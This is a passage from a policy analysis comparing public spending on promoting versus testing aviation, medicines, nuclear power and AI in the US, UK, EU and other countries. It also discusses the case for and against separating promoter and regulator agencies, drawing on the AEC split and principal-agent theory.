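Aviation is the only one of the three sectors in which evaluation costs more than promotion on the main count, because the FAA's safety organization does such a wide range of work. Besides certifying aircraft, it oversees airlines, repair stations, pilots, mechanics and the FAA's own air traffic controllers. It also runs medical certification, investigates accidents and checks the transport of dangerous goods. Salaries and benefits make up 84 percent of the organization's budget, since most of this work consists of visits, observation and document review.

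The Aircraft Certification Service, which approves designs, checks production and monitors the safety of aircraft in service, does the work closest to examining a new technology. The AIA puts its budget at $379 million, which is 21 percent of the safety organization's budget. Counting only this amount raises aviation's ratio from 0.5:1 to 2.5:1, above the main ratio for nuclear power. The whole safety organization's budget is the better measure of how much the government spends on keeping flying safe, but the certification budget is more relevant to whether examination keeps up with new aircraft.

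How the FAA's $290 million in research is classified makes less difference. Treating all of it as promotion raises the main ratio only to 0.7:1. Some of it plainly is promotion, including the $38.5 million the AIA lists for a program to bring quieter and more efficient aircraft into service and the $35.5 million it lists for a university center on fuels and the environment. Counting only those two items as promotion would give about 0.6:1.

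Airport grants are a bigger problem for the claim that aviation spends more on evaluation. The FAA had $4.6 billion in regular airport grants for FY2026, which also help people use aircraft. Including them would raise the ratio to 3.1:1. The main count leaves them out because runways serve old and new aircraft alike, just as the count for nuclear power leaves out the electricity grid. Aviation's ratio is therefore below 1:1 only when aeronautical research, rather than all public support for flying, is compared with safety oversight.

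Fees pay for almost none of the FAA's examination. The agency expected to collect $11.6 million in FY2026 for certifying foreign repair stations, equal to 0.6 percent of the safety organization's budget. Its largest fee, about $167 million from aircraft crossing American-controlled airspace, goes to subsidies for flights to small communities. Passengers and airlines pay taxes on tickets and fuel into a trust fund that would supply 96 percent of the FAA's operating budget under the FY2027 request, but an aircraft maker's tax bill does not depend on how much examination its designs need.

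Congress and the administration disagree much more about promotion than about evaluation. For FY2027 the administration requested $610 million for NASA aeronautics, a cut of 35 percent, and $1,836 million for the FAA's safety organization, an increase of 2 percent. The ratio of promotion to evaluation would fall to 0.33:1. House appropriators proposed $850 million for NASA aeronautics, which would make the ratio 0.46:1. The Senate commerce committee approved a bill authorizing $974 million, which would make it 0.53:1 if Congress appropriated the full sum.

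The requested increase for the safety organization would pay for 154 new positions. The FAA would assign 63 to overseeing air traffic services, where investigators and international auditors found weaknesses, and 46 to certifying drones, air taxis and other new kinds of aircraft. The remaining 45 would oversee manufacturers and operators, including 24 in the Aircraft Certification Service. The FAA says it has a growing backlog of aircraft certifications and wants more inspectors in the factories of Boeing and its suppliers. Most of the new money would therefore go to oversight other than aircraft certification, so the broad and narrow ratios could move in different directions.

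Enacted amounts can also change during the year. NASA moved $11.5 million of its FY2026 aeronautics money into its construction account, according to OpenOMB's *Aeronautics*, a record of how the White House budget office released the funds. The transfer lowers the unrounded ratio from 0.519:1 to 0.513:1, so using the available budget instead of the enacted one makes no meaningful difference here.

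### How the ratios have moved

The ratio of NIH's budget to the whole FDA's fell from about 13:1 in FY2008 to about 7:1 in FY2024. NIH's budget rose from about $29 billion to about $47 billion, somewhat faster than prices, while the FDA's more than doubled even after inflation. Tobacco regulation, which the FDA took on in 2009, explains only a small part of the drop. Without it, the FY2024 ratio would be between 7:1 and 8:1.

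Company fees produced much of the change. The FDA had no prescription drug fees before a 1992 law authorized them, and by FY2025 fees of all kinds supplied nearly half of its budget. Figures from the Congressional Research Service show how far the drug program now depends on them:

| Human drugs program | FY2021 | FY2026 | FY2027 requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers | $689 million | $685 million | $632 million |
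| Fees | $1,308 million | $1,813 million | $1,905 million |
| Total | $1,997 million | $2,498 million | $2,537 million |

Fees account for all of the growth in spending on drug evaluation since FY2021. The taxpayers' contribution fell slightly in cash terms and by much more after inflation. Spending on promoting medicines has fallen relative to total evaluation spending over the longer period, but it has not fallen relative to the taxpayers' contribution since FY2021.

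Spending on nuclear power has shifted toward promotion. In FY2018 Congress gave the Office of Nuclear Energy about $1.2 billion, and the NRC's own comparison implies that the NRC had about $937 million and 3,186 full-time-equivalent staff. The ratio of promotion to regulation was about 1.3:1, compared with 1.8:1 in FY2026. Over that period, promotion spending grew by almost half in cash terms, while the NRC's budget grew by 4 percent and its staff shrank by 12 percent. Several reactors also closed, so the NRC had fewer plants to inspect.

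Aviation's ratio changed little over the short period for which the accounts are comparable. Congress raised NASA's aeronautics funding from $829 million in FY2021 to $935 million in FY2023 and has kept it there since. The FAA's safety organization received $1,832 million in FY2025, so the ratio of NASA aeronautics funding to FAA safety funding was 0.51:1 that year. It was 0.52:1 in FY2026. The FAA reorganized in FY2026 and set up a separate $49 million office for safety management, so part of the small fall in the safety organization's budget may reflect work that moved elsewhere. The safety organization's staff fell by 229 FTEs.

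### Why European budgets are hard to compare

Europe divides both promotion and evaluation between the EU and its member states, so a single European agency's budget is not directly comparable to that of its American counterpart. The European Medicines Agency coordinates the review of new medicines, but assessors employed by national regulators do most of the scientific work. National governments also fund much of Europe's medical research. Dividing the EU's health research budget by the agency's budget would leave out large amounts of spending on both research and evaluation.

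The European Union Aviation Safety Agency approves aircraft designs, while national authorities oversee most airlines. The agency's work is therefore closer to that of the FAA's Aircraft Certification Service than to the work of the FAA's whole safety organization, so the American ratio of 2.5:1 is a better starting point for comparison than 0.5:1. The European agency also charges manufacturers for certification, which the FAA largely does not.

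Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation is a closer match for the NRC, because it licenses new reactors, inspects operating ones and recovers most of its costs from the companies it regulates. But it also oversees defense sites and the large waste and reprocessing complex at Sellafield, so a British ratio based on its whole budget would include much spending unrelated to evaluating power reactors.

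## Spending ratios in artificial intelligence

The American ratio of spending on promoting AI to spending on testing it ranges from 16:1 to 500:1, depending on which sums one compares. The administration's budget requests for FY2027 give about 44:1 if only the testing center counts as evaluation, nearly three times the ratio for medicines. Britain's ratio is probably between 9:1 and 14:1.

| Promotion | Evaluation | Ratio |
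|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission commitments, years unstated: more than $5,000 million | CAISI, FY2026 ceiling: $10 million | 500:1 |
| Energy Department AI and quantum office, FY2027 requested: $1,200 million | CAISI, FY2026 ceiling: $10 million | 120:1 |
| The same office, FY2027 requested: $1,200 million | The center, FY2027 requested: $27 million | 44:1 |
| The same office, FY2027 requested: $1,200 million | All NIST AI work, FY2026 enacted: $56 million | 21:1 |
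| The same office, FY2027 requested: $1,200 million | All NIST AI work, FY2027 requested: $73 million | 16:1 |
| Energy Department scientific computing, FY2026 enacted: $1,116 million | CAISI, FY2026 base: $11 million | 101:1 |
| Energy Department scientific computing, FY2026 enacted: $1,116 million | All NIST AI work, FY2026 enacted: $56 million | 20:1 |

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission aims to make American science twice as productive within a decade. The Energy Department is building a shared platform of scientific data, AI models, supercomputers and automated laboratories. Teams from national laboratories, universities and companies will use AI on problems such as fusion power, nuclear cleanup and the electricity grid.

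The mission had no defined budget when it began, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026), and the $5 billion figure came eight months later. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee that the money would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies. He also said that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. Much of the $5 billion is therefore probably redirected from existing research funding.

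The ratio of this pledge to CAISI's $10 million is 500:1, but the two sums are not directly comparable. CAISI's money is for one year, while the White House gave no period for the pledge. If agencies spent the pledge evenly over five years, the annual ratio would be 100:1. The pledge also includes datasets and access to research facilities, which may cost the government little extra, and work on weapons components, which a count of civilian spending should leave out.

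The pledge and the center's budget also concern different kinds of AI. The challenges in the White House announcement include finding cures for childhood cancer, predicting how materials behave and searching decades of telescope data. None of them is to build or test a general-purpose frontier model. The spending is still promotion because it spreads the use of AI, but the center would have little to examine in a model that predicts the strength of an alloy.

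IFP traced sums much smaller than the pledge. Before the July announcement, the Energy Department had awarded $320 million for the platform and invited applications for another $294 million. Some of this money came from a 2025 law that provided $150 million for civilian AI-for-science work and $115 million for the nuclear weapons agency. Even if all $614 million were spent in one year, the ratio to CAISI's $11 million would be 56 to 1.

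### The $1.2 billion request

The Energy Department's proposed Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum is a better comparison, because the administration requested its $1.2 billion for a single year. Zhang (2026) reports in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* that the money would support three AI supercomputers, named Lux, Equinox and Solstice, at the Oak Ridge and Argonne national laboratories. It would also pay for laboratory upgrades and research on quantum computers. If quantum research took a quarter of the money, the ratio to the center's $27 million request would fall from 44:1 to 33:1.

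Accounts conflict on where the $1.2 billion would come from. The House Science Committee described it as a reallocation from the department's Office of Science, which funds basic research and which the administration wanted to cut by $1.1 billion. Zhang traced it to unspent hydrogen money. The legislative news service Legis1 reported a proposed transfer of $4.7 billion in unspent infrastructure funds, which is the sum of the $1.2 billion and the $3.5 billion "baseload power" account. The hydrogen explanation is therefore more likely. If it is right, AI would gain at the expense of hydrogen, and little of the $1.2 billion would replace AI research that the Office of Science already funds.

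House appropriators refused the transfer and gave the new office no money. They instead put more money into existing programs, recommending $8.5 billion for the Office of Science, which the administration had wanted to cut to $7.1 billion. Scientific computing would receive $1.18 billion of that, $59 million more than in FY2026. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Energy Water Bill Summary* lists the Genesis Mission among the AI work the increase would support. The committee also asked for more detail on the mission's costs and infrastructure needs, according to AGU (2026), a society of Earth and space scientists.

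The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its own FY2027 bills on November 12. The full-year bills were still unfinished, so the $1.2 billion was only a request. The 44:1 ratio is therefore based on what the administration requested, and the House's choices would produce a different ratio.

In FY2026, the enacted budget of the department's scientific computing program was 101 times CAISI's $11 million. The program runs the department's civilian supercomputers and funds mathematics and computer science. Much of this work is unrelated to AI, which inflates the ratio, but the comparison also omits the National Science Foundation's AI grants, which would raise it.

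### How much of NIST's AI work is evaluation

Counting all of NIST's AI work as evaluation lowers the FY2027 ratio from 44:1 to 16:1, about the same as for medicines. This is generous to the government because the $73 million would pay for more than the center's tests. It would also pay for guidelines, benchmarks and technical standards, which help companies sell AI as well as helping examiners.

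NIST's spending has also differed from its appropriations. In FY2025 it had $51.0 million for AI but committed $38.2 million. It expected to commit $70.0 million in FY2026, $14.0 million more than that year's appropriation. The FY2025 ratio of scientific computing money to NIST's AI money is 20:1 based on what Congress appropriated and 27:1 based on what NIST committed.

Of the $16 million in new activity requested for the center, $11 million would go to rapid testing of American and foreign systems and $5 million to research and published evaluations. NIST expected the center to publish eight testing reports in FY2027 with the increase and four without it. That is about $4 million per additional report, although the money would also pay for other work. The number of reports may no longer be a good measure of the center's work, because by November 2026 it had stopped publishing its research,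 according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

Congress could sharply change the ratio of promotion to testing with sums that are small by its standards. With the requested $1.2 billion for promotion, the $20 million a year in the House science committee's bill would make the ratio 60:1. The $100 million that the bill's sponsor proposed and then withdrew would make it 12:1, below the ratio for medicines.

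### Testing money in other American agencies

Other federal bodies besides CAISI also examine AI. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, has tested whether commercial models reveal dangerous nuclear knowledge. The defense research agency DARPA has funded work on protecting AI systems from deliberate deception. In 2023 the National Science Foundation began making grants under a $20 million program on safe machine learning, partly funded by the philanthropic organization Open Philanthropy.

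Other agencies' spending on testing AI is scattered through larger programs, so a total would be guesswork. These agencies would need to spend about $49 million a year on testing to lower the requested FY2027 ratio from 44:1 to 15.7:1, the ratio for medicines. The national laboratories and the military could plausibly spend that much together. To lower it to 1.8:1, the ratio for nuclear power, the agencies would need to spend more than $600 million, which is very unlikely.

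If other agencies' spending on testing is counted, their spending on promotion should be counted too. Adding the $1,104 million requested for scientific computing to the $1,200 million raises the FY2027 ratio to 85:1. Other agencies would then need to spend about $120 million on testing to bring the ratio down to that of medicines. The ratio of promotion to testing is almost certainly higher for American AI spending than for spending on nuclear power or aviation, but the comparison with medicines is less certain.

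### Britain's AI plan

In its 2025 Spending Review, the British government set aside £2 billion to carry out its AI Opportunities Action Plan. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the money includes:

- £240 million for UK AISI
- up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit, which will support British AI companies
- £48 million for a program that funds PhD students
- a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource, a network of public computers for researchers

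UK AISI's share is 12 percent, or £240 million, which leaves £1,760 million for everything else, a ratio of 7.3:1. The £240 million matches the four yearly sums of £60 million that DSIT later published, so it is the same money and counts only once.

The plan leaves out much of the research budget. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) has committed £1.6 billion directly to AI for 2026 to 2030. Adding this to the rest of the plan gives a ratio of 14:1 but counts some money twice. UKRI's strategy includes up to £250 million for the AI Research Resource, which the plan also expands. It also includes up to £137 million for AI in science and £36 million for a supercomputer at Cambridge, both of which the government had announced earlier.

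| British count, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Promotion | Ratio to UK AISI's £240 million |
|---|---|---|
| AI plan without UK AISI | £1,760 million | 7.3:1 |
| UKRI's AI money alone | £1,600 million | 6.7:1 |
| Both, assuming no overlap | £3,360 million | 14:1 |
| Both, less £250 million for public computing | £3,110 million | 13:1 |
| Both, less all £423 million announced earlier | £2,937 million | 12:1 |
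| Both, with the largest plausible overlap | £2,100 million | 9:1 |

The last count assumes that UKRI will spend all of the plan's money except the shares of UK AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit. This is unlikely, but it sets a lower limit. The most reasonable figure is about 13:1, because public computing is the only item that clearly appears in both totals. Leaving out the Sovereign AI Unit, whose investments the government may recover, would lower the ratio to 11:1.

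UKRI's money funds some evaluation, since one of its six priorities is "responsible and trustworthy AI". If 5 percent of the £1.6 billion paid for research on testing, counting that £80 million as testing would lower the ratio from 13:1 to about 9:1. However, UKRI says its wider budget contains significant AI spending beyond the £1.6 billion, and including it would raise the ratio.

The British figures for promotion and testing are plans, but they cover the same four years, unlike the Genesis pledge and CAISI's budget. Britain's lower ratio comes mainly from its larger testing budget. The Associated Press put CAISI's $10 million at about one eighth of UK AISI's budget. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, so Britain spends roughly sixty times as much on its institute relative to its economy. If Congress granted the $27 million request, CAISI would still have about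 a third of UK AISI's budget.

### The European Union

The EU promotes AI mainly by funding public computing. According to the European Commission, the EU and its member states are investing €10 billion in supercomputers and "AI factories" from 2021 to 2027, an average of about €1.4 billion a year. AI factories are computing centers with support staff where researchers and small companies can train models. The total includes supercomputers that scientists also use for other work.

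In February 2025 the European Commission announced a further €20 billion for "gigafactories", much larger centers for training the most advanced models. Private investors are to provide much of this money, so only part of it counts as public spending.

The cost of enforcement is harder to isolate, because the EU AI Office also promotes AI and its officials' salaries come from the Commission's general budget. One identifiable cost is a 2025 Commission tender, worth up to €9.08 million, for technical help with examining models for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. If the Commission spent all of this in one year and nothing else on enforcement, the ratio of AI factories money to enforcement spending would be about 157:1.

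Including salaries would lower that figure considerably. A hundred enforcement officials costing €150,000 each would add €15 million and bring the ratio to about 59:1. To match Britain's 13:1, the EU would have to spend about €110 million a year on enforcement. These estimates leave out spending by national authorities, which will enforce most of the AI Act's rules on particular uses of AI. They also leave out public money for gigafactories, which would raise the ratio.

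### Canada, India and East Asia

Canada and India each announced funding for AI promotion and safety in a single package covering the same period, so their ratios are easier to calculate. Canada's 2024 budget contained C$2.4 billion for AI, including C$2 billion for computing and C$50 million over five years for a new AI safety institute. The ratio of the rest of the package to the institute's share was 47:1. The package also included C$5.1 million for an office to enforce a planned AI law. Counting the office's funding as evaluation lowers the ratio to 43:1, but the bill lapsed in January 2025 without passing.

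In March 2024 India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year program worth ₹103.7 billion. Its largest part is computing, at ₹45.6 billion. "Safe and Trusted AI" received ₹205 million, so the ratio of total funding to safety funding is about 506:1. This is almost the same as the American headline figure, but it is a much fairer comparison because both sums come from one program and cover the same period. The safety money pays for research on subjects such as bias and the detection of faked images, so the ratio still does not measure spending on testing frontier models.

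| | Yearly testing or safety money | Basis | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £60 million (about $80 million) | Planned, 2026/27 | 13:1 |
| United States | $27 million | Requested, FY2027 | 44:1 |
| Canada | C$10 million (about $7 million) | Average of 2024 five-year budget | 47:1 |
| India | ₹41 million (about $0.5 million) | Average of 2024 five-year program | 506:1 |

The best-known spending totals for East Asia are too broad to give a comparable ratio of promotion to testing. South Korea's government proposed about 10 trillion won for AI in its 2026 budget, including money to spread AI through industry and public services. The country's AI Safety Institute is part of a state electronics laboratory whose budget covers many other technologies. Japan announced ¥10 trillion of public support through 2030, but this covers semiconductors as well as AI and includes loans and guarantees.

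China created a state-backed AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan in January 2025. The fund buys stakes in companies, so its size is not a yearly cost to the public. Several Chinese organizations examine AI, so a single institute's budget would understate what the country spends on that work.

Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of advanced AI in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*. Their review did not use budgets, but it suggests that weak evaluation is common. Most countries did relatively well on institutions and organization but worse on technical evaluation and on checking whether developers comply. Fewer than 30 percent had stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents. The review relied on public information, so it may have missed confidential testing, particularly by security agencies.

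### Private spending on frontier AI

Private spending far exceeds public testing budgets, and the gap is much wider in AI than in drugs. IFP put recent industry investment in new AI data centers at more than $100 billion, about 10,000 times CAISI's $10 million and 3,700 times the $27 million request. The drug industry also spends roughly $100 billion a year on research and development, about 32 times the FDA's $3.1 billion for examining drugs and biologics.

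Appropriators can, at least in principle, move money from supercomputers to testing, but they cannot redirect a company's construction budget. A ratio of 10,000:1 is therefore not evidence that the government has favored promotion.

The private figure matters more for whether public examiners can keep up. Companies that spend at this scale can bid up the salaries of the specialists testing bodies need, and they may use more computing power than any public body could afford. But the examiners' workload does not grow in proportion to industry's spending. Much of a new data center's capacity may serve customers of existing models, and a model that costs ten times as much to train does not necessarily take ten times as long to test.

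Private spending also roughly indicates how much the industry could afford to pay for testing. A charge of 0.1 percent on $100 billion of investment would raise $100 million, nearly four times the center's FY2027 request.

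## Separating the agency that promotes from the agency that tests

When one agency both promotes and tests a technology, its managers divide much of the money and attention between the two jobs. The United States and Japan each split up a nuclear power agency that did both, after critics complained that promotion was taking priority over safety. In AI, American and European officials have each combined both jobs in one body again.

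### Why testing tends to lose inside one agency

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who has several duties, some easier to measure than others. One example is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics of such schemes expect teachers to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Paying this way therefore changes what teachers work on as well as how hard they work.

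The same model can describe an official who both promotes reactors and checks their safety. In a simple version, the official's reward is:

- Reward = fixed amount + *a* × measured promotion + *b* × measured safety

Promotion is fairly easy to measure, for example by counting the reactors that companies order. Safety is much harder, because a year without an accident may reflect careful examination or luck. An official who dislikes risk will want compensation for a reward that depends on luck. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, that compensation is:

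- Cost of risk = ½ × *r* × (*a*² × error variance for promotion + *b*² × error variance for safety)

Here *r* is how strongly the official dislikes risk. The safety measure has a large error, so a high *b* is expensive and the employer keeps it low. Suppose *a* is 3, *b* is 1, and an hour of either job is equally tiring and adds one unit to that job's measure. Each hour moved from safety to promotion raises the expected reward by 2, so the official has no reason to spend any time on safety. The employer can prevent this by lowering *a* too, even to zero, which leaves a fixed salary. That works only if the official will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

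Another solution in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model is to give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. The employer can then reward the first person strongly for results without drawing effort away from the other tasks. This is the economic case for separating a promoter from an examiner. The model implies that separation can still fail if politicians judge the examiner by how many licenses it issues or how quickly it issues them.

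In *Too Many Things to Do*, the legal scholar Biber (2009) applied the argument to government agencies. Civil servants mostly earn fixed salaries, but Congress can reward or punish an agency through its budget, its powers and public hearings, and the president can replace the agency's leaders. Biber concluded that agencies will neglect goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with goals that are easier to measure. This can happen even when officials care about every goal and no company has influenced them.

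The case for separate agencies depends largely on whether promoting a technology conflicts with making it safe. Over decades, safety helps promotion because one bad accident can ruin an industry. But within a single budget year, an engineer who is helping a company finish a design has less time to look for faults in it.

Biber doubted that splitting agencies was a general solution, because one decision often affects several goals. An agency that specializes in testing also has more than one goal. The FDA, for example, must keep unsafe drugs off the market and give patients quick access to good ones. Congress can instead let a second agency comment on the first one's decisions or block them. Comments take few resources but are easy to ignore. Letting the second agency block decisions is more effective, but it can cause delay and lawsuits.

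### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run US nuclear programs, which were then mainly military. A 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies and left the AEC with three jobs: making weapons, promoting commercial reactors and protecting the public from their hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own account, concluded that these jobs proved incompatible within a single agency.

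Promotion had visible targets, such as the number of nuclear plants to be built. By August 1955, five power companies or groups of companies had announced plans for nuclear plants, which surprised and pleased the AEC. Many in Congress still thought progress was too slow and feared that Britain and the Soviet Union would take the lead. In 1956, a bill ordering the AEC to build six pilot plants narrowly failed. Safety had no comparable measure, and engineers did not yet know basic things such as how radiation would affect reactor materials.

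AEC officials thought safety was important, since they knew an accident could set the industry back by years, but they also worried about strict rules. Commissioner Willard Libby warned in 1955 that nuclear power could be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". The AEC let companies start building before they had resolved every safety question, and checked the finished plant before allowing it to operate.

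A dispute in 1956 showed how promotion could affect a safety decision. A group of power companies led by Detroit Edison asked to build a fast breeder reactor, a design that produces more nuclear fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of Detroit. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, had reservations, but the AEC granted a construction permit. In 1957 Congress made the committee permanent and required it to publish its reports on reactor applications. This arrangement resembled Biber's first alternative, because the committee could comment publicly but not block a permit.

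The AEC also tried to separate the two jobs internally. From 1961 its director of regulation reported directly to the commissioners instead of to the general manager, who ran the promotional programs. But the same commissioners oversaw both sides, and the division that developed reactors controlled much of the money for safety research. In the late 1960s and early 1970s that division gave priority to the breeder reactor, while the regulatory staff wanted more research on the ordinary reactors that companies were already building. The AEC moved safety research to a separate division only in 1973.

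The regulatory side also borrowed staff. In September 1973 it had 98 full-time workers from ten AEC contractors, usually for two years at a time, according to a letter the Comptroller General, the head of GAO, sent to the AEC. That equaled about 5 percent of the regulatory staff who later moved to the NRC.

By then the AEC's critics included scientists, environmental groups and members of Congress. In 1971 a federal court ordered it to review the environmental effects of new plants much more thoroughly. Hearings on whether emergency cooling systems would work ran on and off from January 1972 to July 1973. The AEC responded by merging seven regulatory divisions into three and hiring more licensing staff, so that staff was already growing before Congress separated regulation from promotion.

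President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation on January 19, 1975, and a new Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and weapons. The latter agency became part of the Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). Congress wanted the law to strengthen regulation and, after the 1973 oil crisis, to bring the government's scattered energy research together.

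The energy research agency received 6,320 of the AEC's employees and the NRC received 1,970, according to the Energy Department historian Alice Buck. The ratio of about 3:1 overstates how far nuclear power's promoters outnumbered its regulators, because many of the 6,320 worked on weapons.

Separation gave Congress a distinct budget for the new regulator, the NRC, which it could then increase. In April 1975 Congress sent President Ford a bill authorizing a further $50.2 million for the NRC that fiscal year. Most of this, $32.8 million, was needed because of an accounting change, as the AEC had used its revenue to reduce the appropriation it required. For FY1976 Congress authorized $222.9 million, more than the administration had requested, so that the NRC could hire additional inspection and enforcement staff.

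Splitting up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) did not immediately change the regulator's habits. Four of the first five commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had worked for or with the AEC, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*. This preserved expertise, but may also have preserved attitudes. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that the AEC's promotional outlook still influenced some of the NRC's work.

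### Japan and the Federal Aviation Administration

Until after the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, Japan kept its nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, in the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission had only an advisory role. By August 2011 the government planned to merge the two and move the combined agency to the Environment Ministry, according to *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012).

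In 2012, Japan's parliament created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is attached to the Environment Ministry but makes its own decisions. Five commissioners lead the authority, which began work that September. The law that created it also restricted its officials from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. An inspector who expects to be promoted within the industry ministry has a reason to avoid angering it, even while working for an independent agency.

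The new authority set stricter standards, and most of Japan's reactors stayed shut for years. But the accident had also changed public opinion, the courts and local politics, so we cannot tell how much of the long shutdown was due to moving the regulator.

The FAA's change was smaller. In 1996, a few months after the crash of a ValuJet airliner in Florida killed all 110 people on board, Congress made safety and security the agency's highest priorities and deleted "promoting" civil aviation from its duties. It did not split the agency, so the same leaders remained in charge of both safety and the growth of air travel. Biber noted that the federal code of 2000 still required the FAA's head to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics".

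### The case against separation

Carrigan tested whether regulators with other duties perform worse. Between 2002 and 2008, the White House budget office had scored almost every federal program from 0 to 100 on how well it met its goals. Carrigan combined the scores of 1,062 programs into averages for 144 agencies.

| Agencies | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 |
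| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulation and other duties | 38 | 47.9 |

The combined agencies scored about 9 points lower than all the others together, and the gap was about as large after Carrigan controlled for the agencies' politics and budgets. Carrigan's estimates imply that scores were lowest where regulation took about two fifths of an agency's money, which would fit the idea that priorities are least clear when spending is split roughly evenly. Employees of combined agencies were also slightly less likely to feel sure how their work related to the agency's goals.

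But within combined agencies, regulatory programs scored slightly higher on average than other programs (49.0 versus 48.2). If promotion regularly crowded out testing, one would expect the regulatory programs to score clearly lower.

This evidence is limited because a program with modest safety goals can score well while missing serious dangers, and because many of the 38 agencies do not promote the industry they regulate. A later analysis, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), is more relevant to agencies that do both. It found that agencies with more programs performed worse, largely because they more often had to take conflicting stances toward the same people or companies. An agency that must help a company and also look for faults in its product faces this kind of conflict.

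Carrigan's main case was the Minerals Management Service, which leased offshore areas to oil companies, collected the government's revenue and regulated drilling. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Interior Department split it into three parts. Many people blamed its revenue role for weak regulation, but Carrigan found that the revenue and drilling staffs worked in different places, used different computer systems and had little contact. The leasing and regulatory staffs did work closely together, and Carrigan did not rule out that this weakened oversight. The government had combined these two staffs in 1982 because the agencies that previously shared the work sometimes duplicated tasks and sometimes overlooked them.

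Separating the two agencies can reduce expertise and coordination. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) shows with a formal model that one agency can do better than two when its tasks depend on each other, even though conflicting goals do some harm. For example, an examiner of AI models needs the same knowledge of how models work as a government scientist who builds them. A small testing agency would also need its own managers, lawyers and computer systems, and this overhead takes almost a third of the NRC's much larger budget.

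A separate regulator may also have fewer political allies, because a promoter gives grants and contracts to universities and companies in many districts, while a regulator mainly imposes costs. A regulator can survive this weakness, as the NRC did when it faced an effort to dismantle it in the early 1980s, which Wellock and Boyle recount. But formal independence did not stop President Donald Trump from dismissing an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025.

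### Moves back toward combination

A 2024 law required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to revise its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. The mission now includes some promotional language, such as "enabling" the use and deployment of nuclear technology, and the agency's priorities include deregulation, according to its *FY 2026 Congressional Budget Justification Summary* (2025). The NRC still doesn't fund reactor development, so this is a change in its goals more than a merger with the agency that promotes nuclear power.

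In May 2025 Trump ordered the Energy Department to authorize privately built test reactors outside its national laboratories, without licenses from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In August the department chose 11 projects from ten companies, which would pay their own costs. The department therefore examines reactors it was created partly to promote. A company that later wants to sell electricity must still get an NRC license.

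The order set a goal of three reactors achieving a self-sustaining chain reaction by July 4, 2026. This target carries the risk described in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, because anyone can see whether a reactor starts on time but few people can judge how carefully the department examined it. A successful start would show that the design works and that approval was fast, but it would reveal much less about the chance of a rare accident.

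The program may also affect later NRC reviews. Another May 2025 order directed the NRC to create a faster route for designs that the Energy or Defense Department had already tested, and not to reexamine risks those departments had addressed. Energy Central, citing Politico, reported that a member of the administration's cost-cutting team told NRC leaders to expect to "rubber stamp" such reactors. If the NRC followed that instruction, the promoting agency's review would largely replace the regulator's.

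Supporters of faster licensing disagree about how much independence the NRC stands to lose. Breakthrough Journal's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* argues that the NRC was never fully independent of the rest of government. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) supports faster and more consistent licensing but warns that reform must not damage public confidence in independent oversight. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* objects that the NRC must consult the Energy and Defense Departments on radiation limits, even though both departments have reasons to want reactors built quickly for AI.

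### Promotion and testing of AI in the same body

The two jobs sit much closer together in AI than in American nuclear power.

| Examiner | Promoter | Where the two come together |
|---|---|---|
| NRC | Department of Energy | White House |
| FDA | NIH | Health department |
| UK AISI | AI programs of its own department | Science and technology department |
| EU AI Office's safety unit | EU AI Office's innovation units | EU AI Office |
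| CAISSI | CAISSI and the rest of NIST | CAISSI itself |

NIST's mission is to promote American innovation and industrial competitiveness through measurement, standards and technology. A March 2026 presentation (NIST, 2026) lists five focus areas for the center. The first is to support the "diffusion and adoption" of AI in the American economy, and two others are to help American AI spread abroad and to protect it from adversaries. The presentation also describes the center's safety tests.

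Combining promotion and testing may help the center get access to models. Its agreements with developers are voluntary, and it shares test results with them confidentially. Companies may cooperate more readily with an agency that also helps them sell their products. But because the center depends on their goodwill, it has a reason to avoid embarrassing them. Moving it out of NIST would not solve this problem unless Congress also gave it a legal right to examine models.

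The EU AI Office has legal powers to evaluate general-purpose models, demand information from developers and impose penalties. It had more than 125 staff in six units, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. One unit handles AI safety and another regulation and compliance. The other four cover robotics and research, innovation policy, health, and uses of AI that benefit society. Giving promotion and testing to different units follows part of Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice, but the same leaders still divide staff and attention among the units. They can count the companies that adopt AI more easily than the harms that the safety unit prevents.

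#### CAISSI and the White House

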